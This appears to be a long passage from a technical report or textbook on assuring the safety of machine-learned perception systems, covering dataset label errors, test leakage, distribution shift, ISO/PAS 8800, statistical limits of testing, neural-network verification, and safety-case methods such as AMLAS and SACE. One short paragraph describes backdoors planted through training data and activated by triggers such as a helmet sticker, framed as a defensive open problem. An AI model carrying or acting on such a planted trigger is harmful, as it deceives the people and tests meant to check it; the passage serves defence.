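A hundred images amount to little more than a single observation if they are successive video frames of one actor in one jacket. Adding five kinds of clothing to the list would increase the combinations to 2,400 and the images to 240,000.

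### Errors in the labels

Labels define what a model should learn and which answers a test counts as right. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels in four widely used public image collections. Annotators marked every possible object in three passes. Others drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then chose its class. The table shows how many objects the original labels missed, as a percentage of the number of original labels.

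| Data set | Scenes | All missing objects | Larger, clearer missing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Streets | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | Streets | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| COCO | Everyday | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | Everyday | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The last column counts only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class had a probability of at least 80%, based on the annotators' votes. Part of the gap between the columns for KITTI comes from a labelling convention, as its creators marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled.

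Which column matters depends on the use. If a pedestrian 20 metres away is 60 pixels tall in the image, the same person is 40 pixels tall at 30 metres, and the stricter count leaves out anyone farther away than that. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 37 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², so the stricter count leaves out people the car should already have detected.

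Missing labels also limit what a test can show. If a person in a test image has no label, the test doesn't count a miss when the detector overlooks them, and it counts a false alarm when the detector finds them. A test set that omits 2% of people can't support a claim that the detector misses only one person in 100,000.

Automatic checks find only some of these errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. They then tried methods that flag disagreements between the labels and a trained detector's output. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors, partly because they cannot flag a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector overlook.

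The 2025 work also shows how a labelling procedure sets requirements. To decide whether a box contained a pedestrian, the researchers multiplied the probability that it held a real person by the probability that the person was standing, walking or running. Someone lying in the road would score close to zero. That label would be accurate under the researchers' definition of a pedestrian, but a car's braking system needs one that includes people lying in the road.

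How much label errors matter depends on what the test results are used for. In the 2026 study, detectors' scores changed with the corrected labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related experiment on the driving data set Argoverse 2. The researchers added realistically sized errors to the positions of the labelled boxes, and a leading detector's scores fell by more than the margin that had put it in first place. Its rivals' scores might have fallen too, so the experiment does not show that the ranking was wrong. A researcher choosing between two detectors can perhaps accept inaccurate scores if the ranking holds, but a safety case usually relies on the score itself.

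### When the test resembles the training

A test shows how well a model handles new inputs only if the inputs really are new. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of breaking this rule. Developers may split neighbouring frames of one video between the training and test sets, or film both sets on the same streets in the same weather. nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two data sets used to teach cars to map their surroundings, include the same places in their training and test sets. When researchers divided the data by location instead, the models' performance dropped significantly.

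Whether it is a fault for training and test data to share a location depends on the claim being made. A shuttle that will only ever serve four streets can reasonably be trained and tested on those streets, provided the test uses different days and different pedestrians, but the result would be little evidence of how the shuttle would perform on any other street.

Ashmore and colleagues describe another kind of leakage, in which the training data contain information that the system won't have in use. For example, hospitals may give distinctive identifiers to patients who already have a diagnosis, and a model can learn to infer the diagnosis from them. Dividing the patients more carefully between the training and test sets doesn't help, because the identifiers reveal the diagnosis in both. A surprisingly strong correlation between one feature and the output can be a sign of this leakage.

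The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, suggests using separate teams for development and testing. In Hawkins, people outside the development team likewise create the verification images and deliberately add hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. But separate teams are not enough if both download the same public images.

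### Synthetic data

Engineers can simulate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film. A simulator also records the position of every object, so it can label the objects without human error. In Hawkins's example, the German images include too little heavy rain, so the developers use generative AI to add it and check a random sample of the results.

It is hard to show that a sign detector that works on simulated images will also work on real ones. IET points out that generated data can only be as representative as the model that produced them. A person checking simulated rain will notice if it falls in the wrong direction, but may not notice that every drop has the same blur, which a network could learn to rely on. One check is to hold back some real images of rain and compare the detector's errors on real and simulated rain. If it misses 2% of signs in simulated rain and 9% in real rain,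 the simulation is too easy. This check is weakest for the rarest scenes, where engineers most need simulation but have few real images.

### When the world stops matching the data

Even a good data set describes only the conditions at the time it was collected. Distribution shift can begin the day after release, and it can undermine a test result in two ways.

In the simpler case, familiar conditions become more or less common. Suppose a warehouse detector misses 0.1% of people in good light and 5% in poor light, and 10% of the test images have poor light. Its overall miss rate is

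0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

In winter, half of the working day has poor light, and the miss rate rises more than fourfold to 2.55%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Engineers could have predicted this if they had recorded the error for each condition, but not from a single overall score.

In the harder case, something new appears, such as a uniform nobody wore during filming. Reweighting old results cannot give an error rate for it. IET adds that the sensors can change as they wear out or lose calibration.

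Inputs in operation arrive without labels, so monitors can give only indirect evidence of error. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, monitors can measure how far current inputs have moved from the training data, watch for changes in the model's confidence, or use a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Repainting the walls could trigger an alarm even though the model still detects workers as well as before, while a kneeling worker may change too few pixels to trigger one. Developers therefore also need to label some operational images later and measure the actual errors. If they discover a shift they had not anticipated, IET expects them to retrain and retest the model and update the assurance case before the system returns to use.

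### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks

The car industry has turned much of this into written requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It treats a data set as something engineers specify, build, check and maintain. The examples in the table are for a pedestrian detector.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The set must include people lying in the road, by day and by night. |
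| Design | Film actors on a closed track and simulate the most dangerous scenes. |
| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the images. |
| Verification | Check that the set contains what the requirements call for. |
| Validation | Check that the set serves its purpose in realistic driving. |
| Maintenance | Add new kinds of scooter as they appear on the roads. |

Safety analysis runs alongside the first three steps. Developers have to identify how the data could be insufficient, what would cause the insufficiency, and whether it could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. They must then specify countermeasures and trace every data requirement to a safety requirement for the AI system. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025) adds that developers must be able to update the data requirements when the vehicle changes or someone discovers a new dangerous scenario.

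Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties of data from the specification. Besides accuracy and completeness, they include independence between data sets, integrity (freedom from corruption) and temporality (whether the data are out of date). They looked for evidence of all nine in the published descriptions of four data sets from real roads. All four descriptions documented integrity and traceability well, but none gave more than partial evidence of accuracy, completeness or representativeness. The data may have these properties, but a safety case needs documented evidence of them.

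ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much data is enough. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. Each project therefore has to justify its own figures, and a figure that is easy to check is not necessarily a good one. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements is for at least 10,000 fully labelled images, which 10,000 images of an empty road would satisfy. They also expect reviewers to ask whether the number suits the operating conditions, which is harder to check. Another sample requirement rejects any image of a pedestrian who is more than 70% hidden. A tool can enforce this limit precisely, but the limit would exclude images of a child who is barely visible between parked cars.

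Developers can also wrongly assume that a component needs no such scrutiny. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An analysis of malfunctions assigned the function no safety integrity level because the driver remained responsible. But if the perception system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go at a dangerous moment, and the paper shows how a problem in the system's learning could lead to this.

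### Gaps that better data leave open

A data set shows what the model should do for the images it contains, but doesn't limit what the model does between them. A detector could find the worker in all 100 images of one combination and miss the same worker in the next image because of a striped scarf. More images make such failures less likely but can't rule them out. Even at 256 by 256 pixels, there are 256^65,536 possible greyscale images, a number with more than 150,000 digits. Almost all of them are meaningless speckle, but nobody can list the rest. Any limit on behaviour between samples has to come from other evidence, such as mathematical proof or bounds from failure-free tests.

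Choosing which conditions to list also takes judgement. The warehouse set covers all 480 combinations of the four features someone chose, but a different team might have included clothing or reflections from a wet floor. Hawkins's deliberately simplified list for traffic signs includes rain and fog but not snow. A tool that checks whether every listed combination is covered can't detect a missing feature. Accident reports and conversations with warehouse staff are more likely to reveal one, and a safety case should record who drew up the list and what they consulted.

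Finally, the people who need to examine the data may not have them. Companies often buy a trained model, or start from one, and the supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret. Hawkins's developers start with a network from an automated truck, which they justify on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. Their five data requirements cover the images they added, but the truck's images also shaped the model. A buyer who tests a model on public images without seeing its training data can't rule out that the supplier trained on them.

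Buyers can fairly test ordinary performance by photographing their own site and keeping the images private. This test is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden response that someone has planted through the training data. The response appears only with a particular trigger, such as a certain sticker on a helmet. Ashmore and colleagues regard finding backdoors as an open problem even for people who have the training data.

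## How far can testing and proof verify a learned system?

Where the training data don't determine how a model behaves, testing can establish an upper limit on how often it fails, and proof can sometimes rule out one kind of failure. Neither meets the standard that the most dangerous uses require, because the tests would take too long and a proof needs a mathematical statement of what to prove.

### What a clean test record shows

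Suppose a warehouse detector encounters n people and misses none of them. If it misses each person with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of such a run is

(1 − p)^n

Engineers often ask for 95% confidence. This means that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would get through the test at most 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

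n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To support a target of one missed person in 100,000 encounters, the detector therefore needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss. If it misses one person during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

The 95% is the probability that a detector just bad enough to miss the target would fail the test, not the probability that a passing detector meets its target. If a team tests 20 detectors that are all just bad enough to miss the target, it should expect one of them to pass.

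In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the bound is

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance, and they would have to do it without a death. The table gives the miles needed to support this claim and two more demanding ones at 95% confidence.

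| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their rate is no higher than the human rate, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Their rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance that the test reveals this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

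The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's research were enough to show a large reduction in serious-injury crashes, but they are only about a fifth of the minimum needed to support a claim about deaths. As cars improve and the death rate from human driving falls, the test needs more miles. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### The same limit in aviation

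Two papers from 1993 had already reached this conclusion for aircraft software. (Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, was disappointed that the RAND study mentions neither.)

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

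Finding and fixing faults through testing can take too long to meet the aviation target. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

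Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress in testing slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours is

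t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone who expects better odds must have some other reason for confidence.

### What breaks the bound

The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, but the trials in a test are often not independent. Suppose the warehouse team records its 300,000 encounters over one week with the same 50 employees, who wear the same clothes throughout. If the detector's success depends mainly on who the person is and what they wear, the test is closer to 50 independent trials than to 300,000. Fifty trials without a miss only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 6%.

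The trials must also represent actual use, because a system's reliability depends on its environment. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The calculation applies to one version of the system, so strictly, every update restarts the count. Engineers who change one part of a conventional program can sometimes show that the rest is unaffected, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. A model that now recognises kneeling workers may have become worse at recognising people who carry boxes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that only a long period without failures gives confidence in a fix. If a manufacturer updated its cars every month and wanted 275 million failure-free miles for each version, it would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night.

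Finally, someone has to notice the failures. A fatal crash is obvious, but if the vehicle fails to detect a person and happens not to hit them, nobody will know unless someone checks the images.

### How to test less

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and listed alternatives such as simulation, scenario testing and small pilot schemes. According to Ladkin's message, Koopman regards their study as dated because researchers have since examined the limits of such calculations in much more depth.

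Scenario tests save time by skipping the uneventful miles. Suppose all fatal failures arise in a known set of dangerous situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, and a car meets one of these every 10,000 miles. If the car fails fatally in one of every 10,000 such situations, it has one fatal failure per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate. Developers could then support a claim to that rate with 30,000 staged trials instead of 300 million miles of driving.

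The saving depends on the list of situations being complete and on knowing how often each one occurs. The trials also have to vary as much as real events do, because pushing the same dummy out from behind the same van 30,000 times would reveal little about how the system responds to children in general.

Burton and others (2026) name controllability, observability and repeatability as the obstacles to such testing. Testers may be unable to create the situation they want, for example because they can't tell real pedestrians how to behave. They may not be able to see why the system acted as it did, or what the people around it were about to do. Two runs of the same test can also differ because the sun has moved or a network has received a slightly different image, so if a system passes after a fix, the fix may not be the reason.

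Simulation makes all three easier, and fast computers can run far more tests than a real fleet. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has relaxed the old limit on the amount of testing. But they add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

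The limit is also less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure if each test took a tenth of a second and the target stayed the same. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour would need about 32 years, and one that receives an input every day would need 16 months. They consider these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check each answer. Still, the figures give designers a reason to rely for safety on a simple protective function that rarely has to act, rather than on a planner that makes ten decisions a second.

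Other evidence can supply some of the confidence that testing cannot, but less than developers might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has succeeded in all n of its projects. For an observer who started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software.

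Developers may also hope to gain reliability by combining two separate systems. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But some people are hard for any detector to see. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and each detector misses 10% of people in hard encounters and none in the others. Each still misses one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors within the hard encounters are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent overall. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with separately written programs in which the gain was also much smaller than independence would imply.

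The reliability developers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how much testing they can pay for. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had ruled out claims beyond a particular figure, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### What it means to prove something about a network

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. The property that researchers most often try to prove for image classifiers is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x₀ if it gives every nearby image the same label:

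if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) = f(x₀)

ε is the most that each value may change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows each one to change by up to two steps, which people can hardly see.

The simplest way to prove this is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take one unit with two inputs, which computes

h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3)

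Suppose the image has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, which gives h = 0.5, and the network answers "person" whenever h is above 0.1. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The unit's output is lowest when x₁ is as small as possible and x₂ as large as possible:

- lowest: 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2
- highest: 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8

Every input in the range therefore gives an h of at least 0.2, so the answer is always "person". This proves local robustness at this image. With ε = 0.2 the proof fails because the range includes an input, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, that gives h = 0 and changes the answer.

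In a larger network, the method can also fail to prove a property that is true, because it overestimates the range of possible values and the error grows from layer to layer. Suppose two units both output x₁, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the method only shows that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, because it uses each unit's range without recording that the two outputs are always equal.

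Better tools track how each unit depends on the inputs and split the input range into smaller parts. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the calculated bounds on the result are −0.1 and 0.1, and the other half of the range gives the same bounds. Splitting again tightens the bounds, but each round can double the number of cases, so the tool may run out of time.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

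Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In each task, a tool must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

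The total makes the tools look more powerful than they are, since nearly a third of the tasks involve tiny networks with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. Another set concerns slight movements of an indoor robot's camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, with images of 32 by 56 pixels.

Networks that researchers trained to be easy to prove robust give a better indication. The researchers gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

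| Images and network | Allowed change ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Robustness greatly reduces accuracy here, since networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The wider network may be more robust than the proofs show, because the tool ran out of time on one image in seven. But a safety case can rely only on the images for which the tool proved robustness.

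The tools can also give wrong answers. The organisers recorded one from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place, about 3% of its answers, although this count includes counterexamples that a tool reported but did not supply. One difficulty is that many methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for borderline cases, but they say the underlying problem remains. In the longer term, they want tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

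Proof is much more useful when the inputs have a physical meaning. The competition still includes ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, as 45 networks with 300 units each. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write a property such as "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for 'no conflict' stays within a set limit". Such a property covers a whole region of flight conditions, not only inputs close to one example. In the original study, checking each property took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. Competitors in 2026 had less than two minutes per property.

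### Why "there is a person in the image" is different

A proof that a detector finds every person needs a condition of the form "if the image contains a person, the output is 'person'". The output is easy to specify, but nobody can define "contains a person" in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers train a detector rather than program it by hand.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that someone has already labelled. It assumes that tiny changes can't turn a person into something else, so the label also applies to nearby images. The guarantee covers only small neighbourhoods around these labelled images. A winter coat changes thousands of pixels by far more than two steps, and an image of a kneeling worker is not close to any image of a standing one. A robust network can also be wrong, since one that answers "no person" to every image is perfectly robust.

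Some researchers have tried to describe larger changes with a second network that generates images. One set of tasks in the competition connects such a generator to a network that reads handwritten digits. The tool has to prove that the digit-reading network correctly reads every slanted version of a digit the generator can produce within a given range. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, and the same idea could cover coats and postures. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so someone has to show that real images are among them.

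### Five challenges for verified AI

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) centres on this difficulty and divides the assurance problem according to what a proof requires. To determine whether a system meets its specification in a given environment, a verification tool needs the specification, a model of the system and a model of the environment. Engineers can often supply all three for conventional software or hardware. For AI systems, Seshia and colleagues identify a challenge in each, and two more in the tools and the design process.

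| Challenge | Example in the warehouse | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Model the environment | Nobody can list everything that workers might do. | Learn parts of the model from data, represent doubt with probabilities, and check the assumptions during operation. |
| Specify the behaviour | "Person" has no definition in terms of pixels. | Specify the whole vehicle first, then derive what the detector must do. |
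| Model the learned system | The detector has millions of weights and a vast range of inputs. | Work with simplified versions, and describe inputs by features such as posture and lighting. |
| Build tools that cope with large systems | The time needed for a proof can grow exponentially. | Prove properties of the parts separately, and search systematically for failures. |
| Design the system to be correct | Engineers may find that a finished network has no useful property to prove. | Train it with the specification in mind, and add a monitor that can switch to a simpler, safe controller. |

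Their advice on specification is the most useful for the person detector. Engineers can't define a person in pixels, but they can require the vehicle to stay at least half a metre away from everyone while it is moving. A simulator knows everyone's position, so a program can check this requirement without examining the images. The program can then search for combinations of posture, lighting and speed that make the vehicle break the rule. A detector error far from the vehicle's path will not count as a failure, so the test reflects harm better than an accuracy score does.

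This search can find failures but can't prove that there are none. The result also depends on how well the simulator represents workers and cameras, so the search makes the second challenge easier but the first one harder. The five categories follow the steps of a proof, so they don't cover decisions that come before or after the proof, such as how much risk is acceptable and who has to accept it.

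### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Seshia, propose a more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They apply the name to any approach with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

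The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty that none will occur. Unlike a test result, it applies to every situation the world model allows, including untested ones.

The warehouse vehicle shows how this could work. Suppose that, in the world model, people move at no more than 3 metres per second, the floor is dry, and the vehicle can always stop within half a second and 50 centimetres. The specification requires that a moving vehicle never touch anyone. In half a second, a person can cover 1.5 metres and the vehicle 50 centimetres, so if the vehicle starts to brake whenever anything is within 2 metres, it will stop before contact. This short proof holds whatever route the learned planner chooses, provided that the planner can't override the brake.

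It does not hold if a worker comes down the aisle at 5 metres per second on a pallet truck, or if someone has spilled oil. The obvious objection to this approach is that it moves the difficulty into the world model. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product and environment may differ from that description. Bridge engineers allow for such differences by making a bridge stronger than their calculations require, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software had a comparable safety margin.

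Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model is hard to build, but reply that it only has to cover what matters to the specification and need not be exact. It can be conservative, using ranges instead of single values and several rival hypotheses instead of one. AI could help people write such models, and experts could then inspect them, which they cannot do with assumptions encoded in a network's weights. During operation, a monitor could compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a safe fallback when the two don't match.

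This answer is convincing for the vehicle and its brake. Distances and speeds are easy to model cautiously, and a reviewer can ask about pallet trucks because the speed limit is written down. The answer is weaker in more open environments. On a city street, a model in which any pedestrian could step into the road at any moment would keep a car at walking pace, while a less cautious model would omit some accidents. A monitor may also detect the oil only once the vehicle has begun to slide. For a general-purpose model that talks to people, the world model would have to describe how they respond to what they read, and nobody can describe that mathematically well enough to support a proof.

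### Proof becomes cheap for ordinary code

Until recently, the labour required was a major obstacle to proving even conventional software correct. The proof for seL4, the central part of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would vastly reduce this labour. Language models' mistakes matter little in this task because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model can try again.

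The prediction soon began to come true. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to repair faults it found in the code.

These proofs are valid, but each one covers only the property that someone chose. For example, the proof for a library used with RISC-V computer chips shows that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error, provided the programs do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. Such a program can still calculate the wrong result. The A320's software at Warsaw met its specification, so a proof that it did would have succeeded. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the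 work is in choosing the right property, and that choice is still subject to the semantic gap between intention and specification.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false in practice. Such evidence would be more valuable now that developers can produce many more proofs. It could show how often these failures came from the proof checker and how often they came from false assumptions.

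Proofs that take little effort still help with a learned system, because much of it is conventional code. In the blade machine with a camera, developers could prove that the program never reads outside the image, always finishes in time and cuts the power whenever the network detects a hand. These proofs would not show that the network will detect a hand in a wet glove, but developers would know that the remaining danger from the software comes from the network's errors.

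## How does evidence about a model support a case for the whole system?

The harm a network's errors cause depends on whether they cluster and on how the rest of the system responds to them. Fang and Johnson list the missing link between errors and harm as one of three places where the safety argument breaks down.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and the car fails to brake in time only if the detector misses the same person ten times in a row. Let r be the probability that the detector misses someone it also missed in the previous frame. The probability that ten given frames are all misses is then

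0.01 × r⁹

| r | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (misses are independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,200 |
| 90% | 1 in 258 |
| 100% (misses are fully correlated) | 1 in 100 |

A test report with a miss rate of 1% is consistent with every row. Testing on separate photographs can't show which row applies, because r is defined only for sequences of images. Even with video, engineers need to know how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate, which depends on its speed and brakes.

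### AMLAS: from the hazard to the model and back

AMLAS, the method Hawkins and colleagues developed at York, starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and returns to them at the end. The examples in the table are for a car that must detect people at a crossing.

| Stage | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. | From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. |
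| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model. | Detect people with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose, and locate them to within 5 pixels. |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification. | Film from the height of the car's own camera. |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and check it against the internal test data. | Train again if accuracy is below 93%. |
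| 5. Verification | Have independent testers check each requirement on data the developers have not seen. | Blur parts of the images, as dirt on the lens would. |
| 6. Deployment | Build the model into the system and test the system in realistic scenarios. | Return control to the driver if it gets too dark. |

Each stage produces part of the written argument that forms the component's safety case. The first stage can make the later ones easier. For example, if a conventional sensor also detects obstacles, the developers may be able to require less of the network. The second stage has to reflect that some errors matter more than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, although both count as one error in an accuracy score.

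The last stage deals with the errors that remain. In one of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but can't achieve this in every frame. The car therefore accepts the majority result from a series of frames, which compensates for errors in single images. How well this works depends on how strongly errors are correlated between frames. With five frames and independent errors, a detector that is right 80% of the time gives the right majority about 94% of the time. If the errors are fully correlated, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A safety case that relies on a majority vote therefore needs evidence about errors across sequences of frames, which a per-frame accuracy requirement does not call for.

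### SACE and the BIG Argument

AMLAS covers only the learned component, while SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), also from York, covers the system around it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises SACE's argument, whose main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. To support this claim, developers must show that the system is safe within its defined operating context and remains safe if it leaves that context. They identify hazardous scenarios, derive safety requirements and limits on operation from them, and break these down level by level until some apply to a learned component, at which point they use AMLAS.

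At certain points in the argument, the developers also have to justify their confidence in it. For example, the argument fails if they have overlooked a hazardous scenario, so they attach a separate argument about how they searched for scenarios and who reviewed the list.

Studying the operating context can reveal problems that no test of a model would. Habli and colleagues cite a study of how intensive-care staff give drugs through a drip. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may start the drug on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. An AI system that waited for the electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

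The BIG Argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") combines four arguments into one safety case:

- an ethical argument that the benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed
- a system argument, based on SACE
- an argument for each model trained for a specific purpose, based on AMLAS
- an argument for any general-purpose model that the system uses.

One of its examples is a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network and alerts the emergency services. A missed fire may spread, and a false alarm may leave crews unavailable for a real fire. The requirements are to identify 95% of the active wildfires the satellite observes in the area, locate each to within 200 metres, alert the services within three hours of the fire starting, and raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. The first requirement is closer to the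 harm than an accuracy score would be because it counts fires, not images. A network that recognised every large fire in hundreds of images but never recognised a small one could have excellent accuracy per image and still fail this requirement.

Another example follows a hazard into the training process. It concerns a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, as the AI Clinician does. A sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor can make a patient's blood pressure fall or rise dangerously. The researchers found that the model recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. They gave the model information about the previous dose and added a penalty to the quantity it minimises in training:

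λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and increases for larger changes, with λ setting its weight. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8% of cases. A reviewer can trace this number to a specific danger to patients, as the BIG Argument is intended to allow. But 8% is still more than twice the doctors' rate. The comparison also uses past records, so it doesn't show that patients would do better.

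Habli and colleagues provide a structure and short examples, not a complete case. They say case studies of actual AI systems are urgently needed.

### Burton's causal model

AMLAS and SACE guide developers on which claims to connect, but less on how much each piece of evidence contributes. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) approaches this by tracing how a failure occurs. A cause, such as too few images of kneeling workers, leaves an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition, such as a worker who kneels, exposes the insufficiency and produces an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if the rest of the system does not compensate for it.

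Burton sorts the evidence into four categories according to where it applies in this chain.

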